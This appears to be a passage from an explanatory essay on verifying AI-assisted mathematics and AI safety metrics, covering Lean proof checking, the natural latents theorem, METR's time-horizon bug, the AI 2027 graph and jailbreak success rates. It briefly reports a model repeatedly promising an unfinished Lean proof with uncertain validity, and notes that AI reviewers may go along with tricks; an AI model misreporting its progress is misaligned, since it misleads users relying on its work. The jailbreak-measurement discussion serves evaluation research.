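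Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote rule-based checkers that look for hazards such as division without a guard against zero. They ran them on 13 versions of five problem collections that researchers use to test AI provers, with 10,318 problems in total. The checkers issued 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, they also produced a certificate of a definite error, such as a counterexample or contradictory hypotheses, which make any conclusion provable. (One sentence of the paper gives 399, but its table adds up to 398.) Neither the number of warnings nor the number of certificates can serve as a rate of misformalisation, because many problems appear in several versions and half of the certified cases come from axioms in a single collection.

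Rule-based checkers can't determine whether a theorem means what its author intended, so the team also tested language models on 92 problems with known labels, asking about six kinds of error in each. GPT-5.2 had a recall of 0.91 and a precision of 0.24, which means it raised about three false alarms for every real error it found. It did best on wrong definitions and missing conditions, where the difference between the two texts is often explicit. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect checker, was 0.54 for wrong definitions but only 0.15 for mistranslated content.

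GPT-5.2 is now several versions old. The Annals audit shows that newer models can find errors that experts overlooked, but Browning and colleagues don't say how many false alarms they discarded. For now, language models look useful for choosing which statements a person should reread, but unsafe as the only check on whether a statement is faithful.

Misformalised problems also distort the scores of AI systems tested on them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 statements with proven faults. Two AI provers had solved none of them because they were unprovable. After corrections, one prover solved 3 and the other solved 2. Statements that are too weak raise scores instead.

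### Compiling, proving and the kernel

Checking that the code compiles can be difficult for a large proof. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. The Xena Project's author tried to compile it at Anthropic's request, ran out of memory, and succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Small projects can stop compiling because Lean changes quickly. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a self-audit in which the four questions were applied to the 26 Lean files of a website written by AI agents. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and a reader could not always tell which version to use, because only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions specified one.

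Code that compiles may still leave the main theorem unproved. The axiom listing described earlier shows a leftover `sorry` or an added axiom, but only if the reader runs it on the right theorem. *ProofVMM* examines a contribution of 21 kernel-accepted theorems to one project. None of them was a step towards proving the project's target theorem, which remained open.

The tool Comparator automates much of this. The user supplies one Lean file with the intended statement and another with the proof. According to its documentation on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, a pass guarantees that the proof is of the same statement, uses only permitted axioms and is accepted by the Lean kernel. Comparator doesn't check the intended statement against the paper, so somebody still has to do that. If the file contains a corollary instead of the conjecture, the proof can pass without warning. *What Has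 Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes LeanTrail, a tool in which a fixed program traces whether each proof is complete and a language model judges whether the statement agrees with the paper.

Researchers have found bugs in Lean's kernel, and its developers have fixed them. Readers can reduce the remaining risk by running a proof through independently written kernels, several of which now come with Lean. Artificial Wasteland used six kernels, and all of them accepted all 26 files. In the same audit, the site's agents found 13 places where its pages claimed more than the files proved, which the kernels could not have detected because they don't process the pages.

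### Does a proof need human readers?

Some critics think these questions miss the main problem. In 1979, the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and simplifying its proof and reusing its ideas. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this argument to OpenAI's release. They object that nobody can be sure the definitions are correct, that the checker itself needs checking, and that a proof is useless if people can't read it.

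Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, shows how hard it can be to get a definition right. It relates the numbers of corners (V), edges (E) and faces (F) of a solid. The formula holds for a cube, but V − E + F is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Mathematicians argued for about a century before they had a definition that excluded such shapes.

The 11 mistranslated Annals theorems justify this worry. But human readers had also missed gaps in the assumptions of seven published theorems, which models found while auditing the translations. The social process and the formal one each caught errors the other had missed. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that formal provers will always fail on truly interesting theorems, which is hard to defend now that Fermat's Last Theorem has a complete Lean proof.

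*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) gives a more precise reason why software can't settle whether definitions are right. To check that a formal statement matches an informal question, a program needs a formal version of the question. Somebody then has to check that version, and so on, until a person judges that certain symbols mean what the question means. The argument seems right, but it doesn't show that this final judgement is a large task. For the classification of finite simple groups, the essential definitions take up about 2% of the code behind the statement, and a reader who has checked them can rely on Lean's kernel to check the proof.

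The objection about checking the checker is weaker. DeMillo and Lipton say that a mathematician who accepts one of these proofs must trust the model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the kernel, the compiler and the operating system. But the mathematician doesn't need to trust the model's reasoning, because the kernel checks the finished proof whoever wrote it. DeMillo and Lipton also cite OpenAI's withdrawals as evidence that the automated process is fragile, but the three withdrawn papers had never been checked in Lean.

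A contradiction in a shared library would make it possible to prove any statement, just as a contradictory axiom would, and AI systems are adding code much faster than people can read it. Guu, writing about a large formalisation, admits that such projects are too big for any one person to check from end to end.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, also hold that a proof must be something people can share and understand. That may describe well what mathematicians want from proofs, but it has no bearing on whether a theorem is true, and sometimes that is what people need to know. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), Peter Scholze asked Lean users in 2020 to check a central theorem of his own theory because he was unsure of it. They finished in July 2022. Similarly, a company that relies on a theorem about its monitoring system mainly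 needs the theorem's bound to be true, although understanding the argument would help its engineers judge whether the assumptions fit their system.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, takes a milder view in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman describes a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists every step, and considers Lean a mechanical form of that scepticism. Friedman believes results that Lean has checked, but regards this as an appeal to authority and doesn't claim to know they are true without studying them personally.

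That is a reasonable standard for personal understanding, but very few people could meet it for the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is more than ten thousand pages long. Most mathematicians who use the classification already rely on the authority of specialists. A Lean proof would at least let them repeat part of the check themselves.

People who formalise mathematics accept much of what critics say about definitions. *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026) leaves the mathematician to judge whether the formal statement is faithful. They disagree more about what proofs are for. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) values mathematics chiefly for its consistency and reliability in support of science. Hales' theorem on sphere packing took about 20 person-years to formalise, which makes sense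 only if certainty is very valuable.

*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* suggests that the 1979 argument was right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the social process would end up. FormalConjectures supports this, since its 511 fixes came from people repeatedly rereading and correcting formal statements, most of which had no proof to read.

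## What happened when an alignment theorem was put through Lean?

The natural latents theorem, mentioned earlier, shows how these kinds of checking work together on a real problem in alignment theory. Its authors published a proof in August 2025. Two readers found a fatal error within two months, and one author replaced the proof a year later with a Lean proof produced with help from language models.

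### What the theorem claims

John Wentworth and David Lorell study when two minds that make the same predictions must also share concepts. They do this partly to learn what an AI's concepts would have to be like for people to translate them reliably.

A natural latent is a variable V that explains what two observed variables, X and Y, have in common and that an observer can recover from either one. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), the post with the first proof, gave an everyday example. Suppose a mirror fogs up and a person in the room gets goosebumps at the same low temperatures. The temperature explains why the fog and the goosebumps occur together. Someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the goosebumps.

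Three quantities, measured in bits, show how far V falls short of this ideal:

- I(X;Y|V), the mediation error, is the information that X still gives about Y to someone who knows V.
- I(V;X|Y) is the information that X adds about V for someone who knows Y.
- I(V;Y|X) is the information that Y adds about V for someone who knows X.

The last two are the redundancy errors. A variable is a stochastic natural latent if all three errors are small. "Stochastic" means that V may stay partly random even for someone who knows both X and Y. The mirror and the goosebumps don't reveal the exact temperature, and adding an unrelated coin flip to V wouldn't change any of the three errors.

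In a deterministic natural latent, X alone must nearly determine V, and so must Y alone. The redundancy errors become H(V|X) and H(V|Y), the uncertainty about V that remains after seeing X or Y. Whether it is cold enough to fog the mirror meets this condition, but the exact temperature does not.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) explains why the deterministic version is better for translation. Suppose Alice's V is an exact deterministic natural latent, and Bob explains the link between X and Y with some other variable, W. Alice can compute V from X alone or from Y alone. X and Y are independent given W, so these two copies of V are too. But the copies are always equal, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. W must therefore fix the value of V, so Bob can always work out Alice's variable from his own. A stochastic latent gives no such guarantee, because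 Alice could attach a coin flip to V that W contains no information about. In the paper's forum version, Wentworth and Lorell recall that an earlier paper, based on stochastic latents, needed an ugly caveat throughout.

Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, though, and the authors might have excluded interesting cases by considering only deterministic ones. They therefore conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too, with errors at most a constant multiple of the stochastic latent's. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof.

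The conjecture is easy to prove if all the errors are zero, because the values of X and Y then fall into separate blocks, and the block's label is a deterministic natural latent. The proof is much harder when there are small errors. Suppose X and Y are each 500 rolls of a die with an unknown bias. Each set of rolls gives a good estimate of the bias but doesn't determine its later decimal places. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover from either set but leaves some correlation between the sets unexplained. A proof has to show that a good compromise always exists.

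### Where the first proof went wrong

Wentworth and Lorell posted their own proof four months after offering the bounty. It relied on a lemma from another of their posts, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), about replacing V with a new variable, V′. In the everyday example, someone looks only at the mirror and draws a temperature, V′, at random from those that fit what they see. The goosebumps then add no information about V′ beyond what the mirror gives, so one redundancy error is zero. According to the lemma, the other is at most 9 times the larger of the two original errors.

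The proof first replaced V with a variable that equals V with some small probability and is otherwise blank. This shrinks all the errors by the same factor, so it seemed enough to prove the lemma for tiny errors. The errors are KL divergences, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Because KL divergences are awkward to add up, the proof then approximated them by squared distances. Finally, it linked the first distribution to the last by three steps, each of length at most √ε, where ε is the limit on the original errors. The total distance is then at most 3√ε, so its square is at most 9ε.

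The second step is invalid. The approximation works only if the two distributions give each outcome nearly the same probability in relative terms, and shrinking the probabilities doesn't change their ratio. For example, shrinking probabilities of 40% and 10% by a factor of 1,000 gives 0.04% and 0.01%. The difference is now tiny, but one probability is still four times the other. If 0.04% is the true probability, the divergence is about 27% larger than the approximation, and further shrinking doesn't reduce this gap. The gap grows without limit as the ratio increases.

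Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the flaw while trying to improve the bound. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Harwood and Gillen, 2026) reports that finding it took them about 20 hours of work on the proof, and verifying it took several more days. According to their comments under the lemma, they had worked through the proof and felt confident of every step, but they also wanted numerical evidence for a tighter bound. Their program returned a case in which the ratio was above 10. One of them spent a full day looking for a bug in the code. They then repeated the calculation with SymPy, which can work to any number of digits, and the counterexample remained.

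Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own tests and attributed them to numerical error. Their published plot suggested that the true constant in the lemma was about 8. With Lorell's help, Gillen and Harwood strengthened the counterexample until the ratio had no upper limit, so no larger constant could make the lemma true. SymPy sometimes lost precision without warning, and the pair eventually switched to Mathematica.

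A numerical test found an error that the two authors and two careful readers had missed, but only because somebody took its surprising result seriously. The authors soon estimated a more than 80% chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. The argument about Alice and Bob doesn't need the lemma, but the claim that deterministic latents lose no generality relied on it. The authors added a correction to the forum version of *Natural Latents*.

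In October 2025, Lorell proved a version of the lemma using a different error measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, whose square root is a true distance. The original conjecture remained open, and Gillen and Harwood kept working on it and found strong numerical support. When X and Y had two values each, the total error of the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one.

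They also had a plan for a proof. As Harwood shows in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, two kinds of deterministic latent are always available. A constant has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is I(X;Y), the information that X and Y share. A copy of X has no mediation error, and its redundancy error is H(X|Y). The conjecture would follow if every stochastic latent's error were at least some fixed fraction of the smallest error these deterministic latents achieve.

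A commenter showed that this can't work. Let X and Y be strings of 2k random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are independent. The shared half is an exact natural latent, but a constant and a copy each have an error of k bits. Harwood and Gillen suggested in January 2026 that an automated prover might settle the conjecture in the next year or two.

### A constant of 1,771

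It took seven months. In August 2026, after about a month of experiments with language models, Lorell posted a Lean proof of the following statement. For any X and Y with finitely many values, there is a function f of X and Y such that, for every latent V,

I(X;Y|f) + H(f|X) + H(f|Y) ≤ 1771 × [I(X;Y|V) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X)].

Lean confirmed that the theorem is true, but its author, Lorell, still couldn't explain why. Lorell had not gone over the proof's internals carefully and published no version in ordinary prose, considering the proof too ugly to show anyone. When a reader asked why such a simple statement was so hard to prove, Lorell had no idea.

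Another reader's attempt to prove the same conjecture shows what Lean added. After the reader had spent about two weeks prompting Claude Fable, the model claimed a similar result with a large constant. The reader didn't trust the proof and asked for a Lean version. The model kept saying it would finish soon, but the reader gave up after another week. By then the model had found and fixed flaws dozens of times, and it was unclear how much of the argument was valid.

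The constant is too large for most practical purposes. To guarantee a deterministic latent with a total error below 0.1 bits, one would need a stochastic latent with a total error below about 0.00006 bits. With a constant of 2, an error of 0.05 bits would be enough. Readers and their models therefore started to narrow the range:

| Best possible constant | Found by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| At least about 1.82 | Gillen and Harwood | Numerical search |
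| At least about 1.838 | Lorell | Numerical tests |
| At most 1,771 | Lorell, with language models | Lean proof |
| At most 698 | A contributor, with Claude Fable | Lean proof |
| At most 96 | A contributor | Addition to Lorell's Lean project |
| At least 1.948 | A reader | Code in a separate repository |

A search can establish a lower bound, because one bad distribution is enough, but it can't establish an upper bound, which has to hold for every distribution. If X and Y have two values each, for example, a program can check a distribution by trying every deterministic latent, since there are only 15 ways to group the four combinations of values. But a search can easily miss the worst case. Lorell had described the true constant as something like 1.838 because that number kept appearing in tests, and the reader's figure of 1.948 showed that this was too low.

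One reader had Claude rebuild the project with the 698 bound from scratch. The check found no `sorry` and only the three standard axioms. It also showed that the improved bound was in a separate theorem, while the project's main theorem still had the bound of 1,771. The announcement of 698 was correct, but anyone who imported the main theorem would have got the weaker result.

Lorell next wanted a simpler proof and a constant between 2 and 5, two goals that may go together. One contributor argued that if the true constant is about 2, a proof that gives 500 probably relies on steps that reveal little about the problem. The reader who had given up on Claude Fable promised to study the proof for as long as it took once somebody reached a small constant.

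### Was it the right theorem?

One commenter thought the AI might well have proved something other than what Lorell intended, which they had seen happen even with short, simple proofs. Somebody had asked models from two companies to compare the Lean statement with the conjecture and look for exploits, and the models reported no problem. But another commenter pointed out that a model reading AI-written text may start to reason like the text's author, and then miss a trick or even go along with it.

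The best evidence came from a reader who had written a formal statement of the conjecture by hand before Lorell's post appeared. This reader used Lorell's files and a little connecting code to prove the older statement, then ran the result through Comparator, which checks a proof against a separately supplied statement. Lorell's models hadn't written the older statement, so they couldn't have weakened it. The two formalisations could still misstate the conjecture in the same way, but that seems unlikely because it uses only standard quantities such as entropy and mutual information. At least one other reader checked the main statement and its definitions and found them correct.

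In a later extension, a contributor used GPT-5.6 to prove a bound in Lean for any number of observed variables. The contributor read the statements and definitions and was satisfied, but then noticed that the proof covered weak natural latents instead of the intended strong ones. An observer can recover a strong latent from any single variable, but may need all the variables except one to recover a weak latent. For 1,000 rolls of a die, the die's bias is a weak latent, because any 999 rolls give about the same estimate of it and a single roll gives almost no information.

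With two variables, "all except one" means one, so the two definitions coincide. Comparing the result with Lorell's original theorem would therefore not have revealed the slip. The contributor later added bounds for strong latents and for everything in between.

### A stronger version that fails

Lorell's theorem limits only the sum of the errors, so f may have a larger mediation error than V. One contributor wanted a stronger result, in which the deterministic latent mediates at least as well as V and its redundancy errors add up to at most a fixed multiple of V's. A reader then posted a counterexample from Claude Opus 5.

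Let X be a fair coin flip, and let Y be a copy of X that is wrong 10% of the time. V equals X with probability 0.1 and is otherwise blank. Given Y, 0.469 bits of uncertainty about X remain, so learning X adds 0.1 × 0.469 ≈ 0.047 bits of information about V. Given X, learning Y adds nothing, so V's total redundancy error is 0.047 bits. X and Y share 0.531 bits of information, which V accounts for only when V isn't blank, so the mediation error is 0.9 × 0.531 ≈ 0.478 bits.

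A constant latent has no redundancy error, but its mediation error is 0.531 bits, which is too high. Every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits. The four combinations of X and Y can be arranged in a ring (00, 01, 11, 10) so that neighbours have the same X or the same Y. If the latent differs between two neighbours, the value they share doesn't determine it, which adds 0.5 × 0.469 ≈ 0.235 bits to the redundancy error. A latent that isn't constant must change value at least twice around the ring, so its redundancy error is at least 0.469 bits, which is exactly the error for a copy of X.

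The deterministic latent's error is thus ten times V's. If V revealed X with probability 0.01, the factor would be 100, so no fixed multiple of V's error can bound the deterministic latent's. V has the smaller error because it switches at random between a copy of X and a constant, and its errors are a weighted average of the errors of those two, while a deterministic latent has to be one or the other.

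Lorell's theorem easily holds in this example, because V's errors add up to 0.525 bits, more than the 0.469 bits for copying X. The counterexample depends on requiring the deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as V. If its mediation error could be 0.054 bits higher than V's, the constant would qualify, with no redundancy error. The contributor agreed that the stronger version was false and began to look for a weaker one that might hold. This didn't require Lean, since a person can check the counterexample with a calculator in a few minutes.

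## Can a checker tell that a metric is misdefined?

The natural latents theorem rests on entropy and mutual information, which have had fixed definitions for decades. Many metrics in AI safety are only a few years old, and researchers are still working out what they mean. A metric can be misdefined because the code uses the wrong formula or because the score has the wrong name. Even with the right formula and name, a score can fail to show what people claim it shows.

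METR's time horizon, probably the best-known metric in the field, has raised all three problems.

### What the time horizon measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The roughly 230 tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take a skilled person from a second to more than 20 hours. METR paid people to do most of the tasks and averaged the times of successful attempts, but it relies on estimates for the rest.

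Each model attempts each task several times. METR then fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success on a task of length t:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t. Each model has its own fitted values of h and β. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

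To find the horizon for some other success rate p, set the chance equal to p and solve for t. Turning both sides upside down and subtracting 1 gives (t/h)^β = 1/p − 1, and therefore

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6. For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25 to the power 1/0.6 is about 0.099. The 80% horizon is therefore about 1.2 hours, a tenth of the 50% horizon. These numbers are close to METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6.

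A program can use the formula to check a report that prints the slope and both horizons, because any two of them determine the third. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the original paper from 2025, the 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than the 50% ones, which implies a slope of about 0.86. But the program has to know which logarithm the researchers used. If they had fitted the curve with base-2 logarithms, a slope of 0.6 would mean an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours, and the formula above would give half that.

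### The penalty in METR's code

To choose h and β, METR meant to look for the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable. This is called maximum likelihood. Until 3 March 2026, as METR explained later that month, the code instead maximised

10 × (log-likelihood) − β².

Statisticians often add a penalty like β² to stop a curve from fitting the noise in a small data set. Here the penalty favoured small values of β, so every curve was a little too shallow.

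An invented example shows why this matters most for strong models. Suppose a model is tested mostly on two-hour tasks and solves 80% of them. A curve through that point reaches 50% at 2 × 4^(1/β) hours, where β is the slope. That is 9.3 hours with a slope of 0.9, and 11.3 hours, or 21% more, if the penalty lowers the slope to 0.8. For a weak model that solves only 20% of the two-hour tasks, the same change lowers the 50% horizon from 26 minutes to 21. The slope matters more when the 50% point is further from most of the data.

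METR found the same pattern in its real results. The penalty had raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones, so it made progress look slightly faster than it was. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

A 20% cut is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a 20% cut had produced that estimate, the original would have been 15 hours, which is well inside the interval. But a confidence interval describes the noise in the sample of tasks, and this error shifted the estimates for all strong models in the same direction.

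METR hasn't named the person who noticed the mistake. Its update log gives only the date of the correction, and its *Progress Report* (2026) lists the correction among the group's outputs. METR credits the longer explanation to Alexander Barry. The fullest account of what went wrong is in The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, an edited interview with METR's founder, Beth Barnes. She says the penalty had little effect while data were plentiful, but began to matter when the best models could do nearly all the tasks and few hard ones remained to constrain the curve. The lesson she drew was to always look at the data on a graph. This suggests a way a person could have caught the error, but doesn't establish how it was actually found.

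A checker that read only METR's published results would have found nothing wrong. The 50% and 80% horizons both came from the same h and β, so they satisfied the formula exactly. Rerunning the code would have reproduced the published numbers, including the penalty's effect.

METR publishes its analysis code and data, so a checker could have gone further. It would have had to find the penalty, work out that METR didn't intend it, and fit the curves again without it. Working out the intention is the hard part, because METR's short description of its method mentions only a logistic curve, which is accurate with or without a penalty, and many good analyses include a penalty on purpose. The corrected code still contains the penalty, for convenience, but multiplies the log-likelihood by 100,000 instead of 10, which makes the penalty negligible. A checker that flagged every penalty term would raise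 a false alarm on the corrected code.

A simulation could have found the problem without any judgement about intentions. It would generate artificial successes and failures from chosen values of h and β, then test whether the code recovers those values. The artificial data would have to represent a strong model with few hard tasks, because with plenty of data the test would pass despite the problem.

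### Tools that compare a paper with its code

Several groups are building checkers that look for differences between papers and code. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) contains 92 real discrepancies and 543 artificial ones. The real ones come from reproducibility papers and from GitHub, where users report problems with published code. Of the 22 language models tested, the best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each detected 43 of the 92 real discrepancies (46.7%).

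Newer models may well do better, but people had already noticed these discrepancies, and unreported ones could be harder to find. The models had particular trouble with details that the paper left out, long inputs, and papers that were not in their training data. METR's penalty would probably have been a hard case because the short description left out something that was in the code.

A checker that only searches the code for each statement in the paper will miss such omissions, because it doesn't check whether each line of code matches a statement. *Dude* (2026) describes a system of several AI agents that searches in both directions. *Dude* defines a discrepancy as any concrete mismatch between the paper and the original code, including mismatches in formulas, algorithms and settings. An undeclared penalty should count under that definition, at least if the paper describes the fit in enough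 detail for the code to contradict it.

### The AI 2027 graph

titotal made this kind of comparison by hand for the *AI 2027* forecast. One of the forecast's two methods starts from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks built by METR. The write-up fits a curve to past scores on these tasks and estimates when AI will match the best human. titotal found that the simulation never uses this curve. It uses dates that each forecaster chose, and one forecaster's most likely date, in mid to late 2025, fell before the curve's 80% range, which ran from early 2026 to early 2027.

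The forecasters replied that they had adjusted the dates for other factors and would explain the adjustment better. titotal also corrected the critique, which had wrongly accused them of leaving the chosen dates out of the write-up. The dates were in a table in another part of it. A language model that misses part of a long document could easily make the same mistake.

The write-up also misleadingly called one of its growth curves "exponential", which normally means that the doubling time stays the same. But the simulation assumes that better AI speeds up AI research and applies this to every curve, so the doubling time shrinks in the "exponential" case too. The forecasters agreed that they should have made this clear.

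The most visible problem was a graph on the *AI 2027* website that showed time horizons rising ever faster, next to results for real AI models. According to its caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, but the simulation used 10%. The plotted curve fitted neither number. The curve took about a year and a half to go from 8 to 16 seconds and about a year to go from 16 to 30, so the doubling time fell by roughly a third in one step.

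titotal searched the code and found nothing that could have produced the graph. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, confirmed that it didn't come from the model and was only meant to give a rough sense of it. By then two of the project's authors had shared versions of it online and compared new AI results with the curve, and one had called it *AI 2027*'s prediction. Lifland then plotted simulation runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the story does, and agreed that the graph did not represent them.

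Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo apologised for the graph in their reply and paid titotal $500 for finding this and other mistakes. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and that the critique had not overturned the forecast's main conclusion. The mistake in the graph doesn't settle that disagreement, because the model never depended on the graph.

Software could easily have caught parts of this. A program that has the caption and the settings can compare 15% with 10%, and another can read doubling times off the plotted points. The simplest safeguard is a rule that a script must generate every graph from the model's output, much as Nguyen and Bagci require for every number. That rule would have exposed a curve with no code behind it. It would not catch a graph of one genuine but unusual run, because that requires somebody to run the simulation many times and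 compare the results, as Lifland did.

### Scores that can't belong together

A reader can sometimes spot a misnamed metric from the printed numbers, without the code. Suppose a paper tests a safety filter on 60 harmful and 140 benign prompts. Its sensitivity, the share of harmful prompts it blocks, is 0.90. Its specificity, the share of benign prompts it lets through, is 0.95. The filter therefore handled 54 harmful and 133 benign prompts correctly, which is 187 out of 200, an accuracy of 0.935.

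If the paper reports an accuracy of 0.925, it contains an error. The 0.925 is probably the balanced accuracy, which is the plain average of sensitivity and specificity. Balanced accuracy weights the two groups equally, whereas accuracy gives more weight to the benign prompts because there are more of them.

Fazekas and Kovács (2023) turned this reasoning into a general test in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*. The simplest version tries every pair of correct counts. In the example, the filter can get 0 to 60 harmful prompts and 0 to 140 benign prompts right, which makes 61 × 141 = 8,601 pairs. For each pair, the program computes all the scores and compares them with the printed ones, allowing for rounding. If no pair fits, the printed scores cannot have come from the test described in the paper being checked. A faster version handles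 large data sets by solving for one count from the other.

The test covers 20 common scores, and *mlscorecheck* (2023) describes a free Python package that runs it. Because the program checks every possibility instead of estimating probabilities, a reported inconsistency is certain, but it could still come from a wrong description of the test set. In the example, an accuracy of 0.925 would be correct if the test set had contained 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts.

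The program can't be sure which measure the authors computed, either. Some papers report the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity (the square root of their product), which here is 0.9247 and also rounds to 0.925. The test proves that the reported number isn't the accuracy on these 200 prompts, but the authors have to say what it is.

A checker cannot detect some swaps between metrics. For example, accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal when a test set has equal numbers of harmful and benign items. A checker can also rarely rule out a score reported alone, because it has nothing to compare the score with. Averages over several rounds of testing are harder to check too, and the method supports only four scores for them.

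The strongest evidence that this works on real papers comes from medical imaging. Fazekas and Kovács applied an earlier version to more than 100 papers on finding blood vessels in images of the retina. The teams had used the same test images, but Fazekas and Kovács concluded that most of the papers ranked methods by figures that were not directly comparable. This can happen if, for example, one team counts the black border around each image, which any program gets right, and another leaves it out. Safety filters and monitors are classifiers too, so the same test would suit papers about them if the authors report how many harmful and benign items they used.

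### Which 80%?

Even experts can find it hard to say what a score's name means. The LessWrong post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. The argument depends on whether an 80% success rate means the model's chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length or its chance on a random task of that length.

A model's success rate on a task of average difficulty can differ greatly from its average success rate across tasks. Suppose a model has a 99%, 80% and 10% chance of success on three tasks of equal length. Its success rate is 80% on the middle task but only 63% on a task picked at random. The post's author thought that METR reported the figure for a task of average difficulty, which makes the model look more capable.

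METR researchers replied in the comments that their method gives something closer to the figure for a random task, because the fit includes every attempt at every task of a given length. For one recent model, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes. The author's analysis gave about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 5 minutes for a random one. The author conceded that the post had described METR's method wrongly, but suspected that METR's number was neither the average-difficulty figure nor the random-task figure.

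Everyone in this exchange could read METR's code and agreed about what it did, but they disagreed about which concept it estimated. A statistician who works with METR had built a third statistical model, also for random tasks, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the newest AI models. A checker might usefully have flagged that "80%" had two meanings, but it could not have settled which one METR's curve was closer to, because that depends on how task difficulty varies.

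### Attack success rates

Researchers who test whether people can trick a model into harmful answers usually report an attack success rate, but papers compute this rate in different ways. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that comparisons between papers often fail because the rates estimate different quantities.

One problem is that an attack's reported success rate depends on the number of attempts per prompt. Suppose each attempt to attack a model has an independent 10% chance of working, whatever the prompt. A team that tries each prompt once will report a success rate of about 10%, while a team that tries each prompt ten times and counts any success will report 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

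A reader can't reliably convert one figure into the other. If the attack always works on one prompt in ten and never on the rest, ten attempts per prompt still give a 10% success rate. Distinguishing this case from others requires the results for each prompt, which a single percentage doesn't contain.

Reported success rates can also differ because of the judge, which for most teams is a program, often a language model, that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. Suppose an attack actually succeeds on 5% of prompts, and two teams use judges that each recognise 90% of the real successes. The first team's judge also counts 10% of the failures as successes, and the second team's counts 2%. The first team will report 14% and the second 6.4%. Unlike a difference caused by the number of attempts, this is a measurement error, because both teams were trying to count the same thing.

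*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) uses this distinction to study how such choices change the conclusions within one benchmark. Its attacks include translation, fictional scenarios, persuasion and automated search. It also cautions that an automated score doesn't establish that anyone could use the answer to do real harm.

The prompts may not be harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* criticises a study that reported success rates above 80% for prompts about political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI's policy prohibited such use. If many of those prompts were innocuous, the models had no reason to refuse them, and a high success rate reveals little about the attack. It helps to know the baseline, which is the share of prompts the model answers without an attack. An attack that reaches 80% has achieved much less if the baseline is 70% than if it is 5%.

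A program could stop many bad comparisons if authors published four facts with every rate: the set of prompts, the number of attempts, the rule for combining the attempts, and the judge. It would reject any ranking of two rates that differ in one of these, as a unit checker rejects adding metres to feet. A language model could probably extract the same facts from most papers that state them. But two teams can agree on all four and still share a poor judge, and people would have to label a sample of the answers to find that out.

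### When the score is right and the conclusion is not

A mechanical test can reveal some weaknesses in a correctly computed metric. METR took the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and changed them so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. In the real data, a few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallow, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper.

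Anyone can write down the rule that better results must not lower a score, and a program can then check whether a metric follows it on thousands of altered data sets. This test can reveal a misdefined metric even when the code does exactly what the formula requires, a case where comparing the code with the formula would never reveal the problem. Researchers could run the test on a new metric before they publish.

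It is much harder to say which curve METR should use. METR reports that other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%, so this choice matters more than the penalty did. One way to compare curves is to fit each one to some of the tasks and predict the results on the rest. A version with one shared slope for all models did best in METR's comparison. That is evidence for the shared slope, but a slightly better prediction doesn't make METR's current curve an error.

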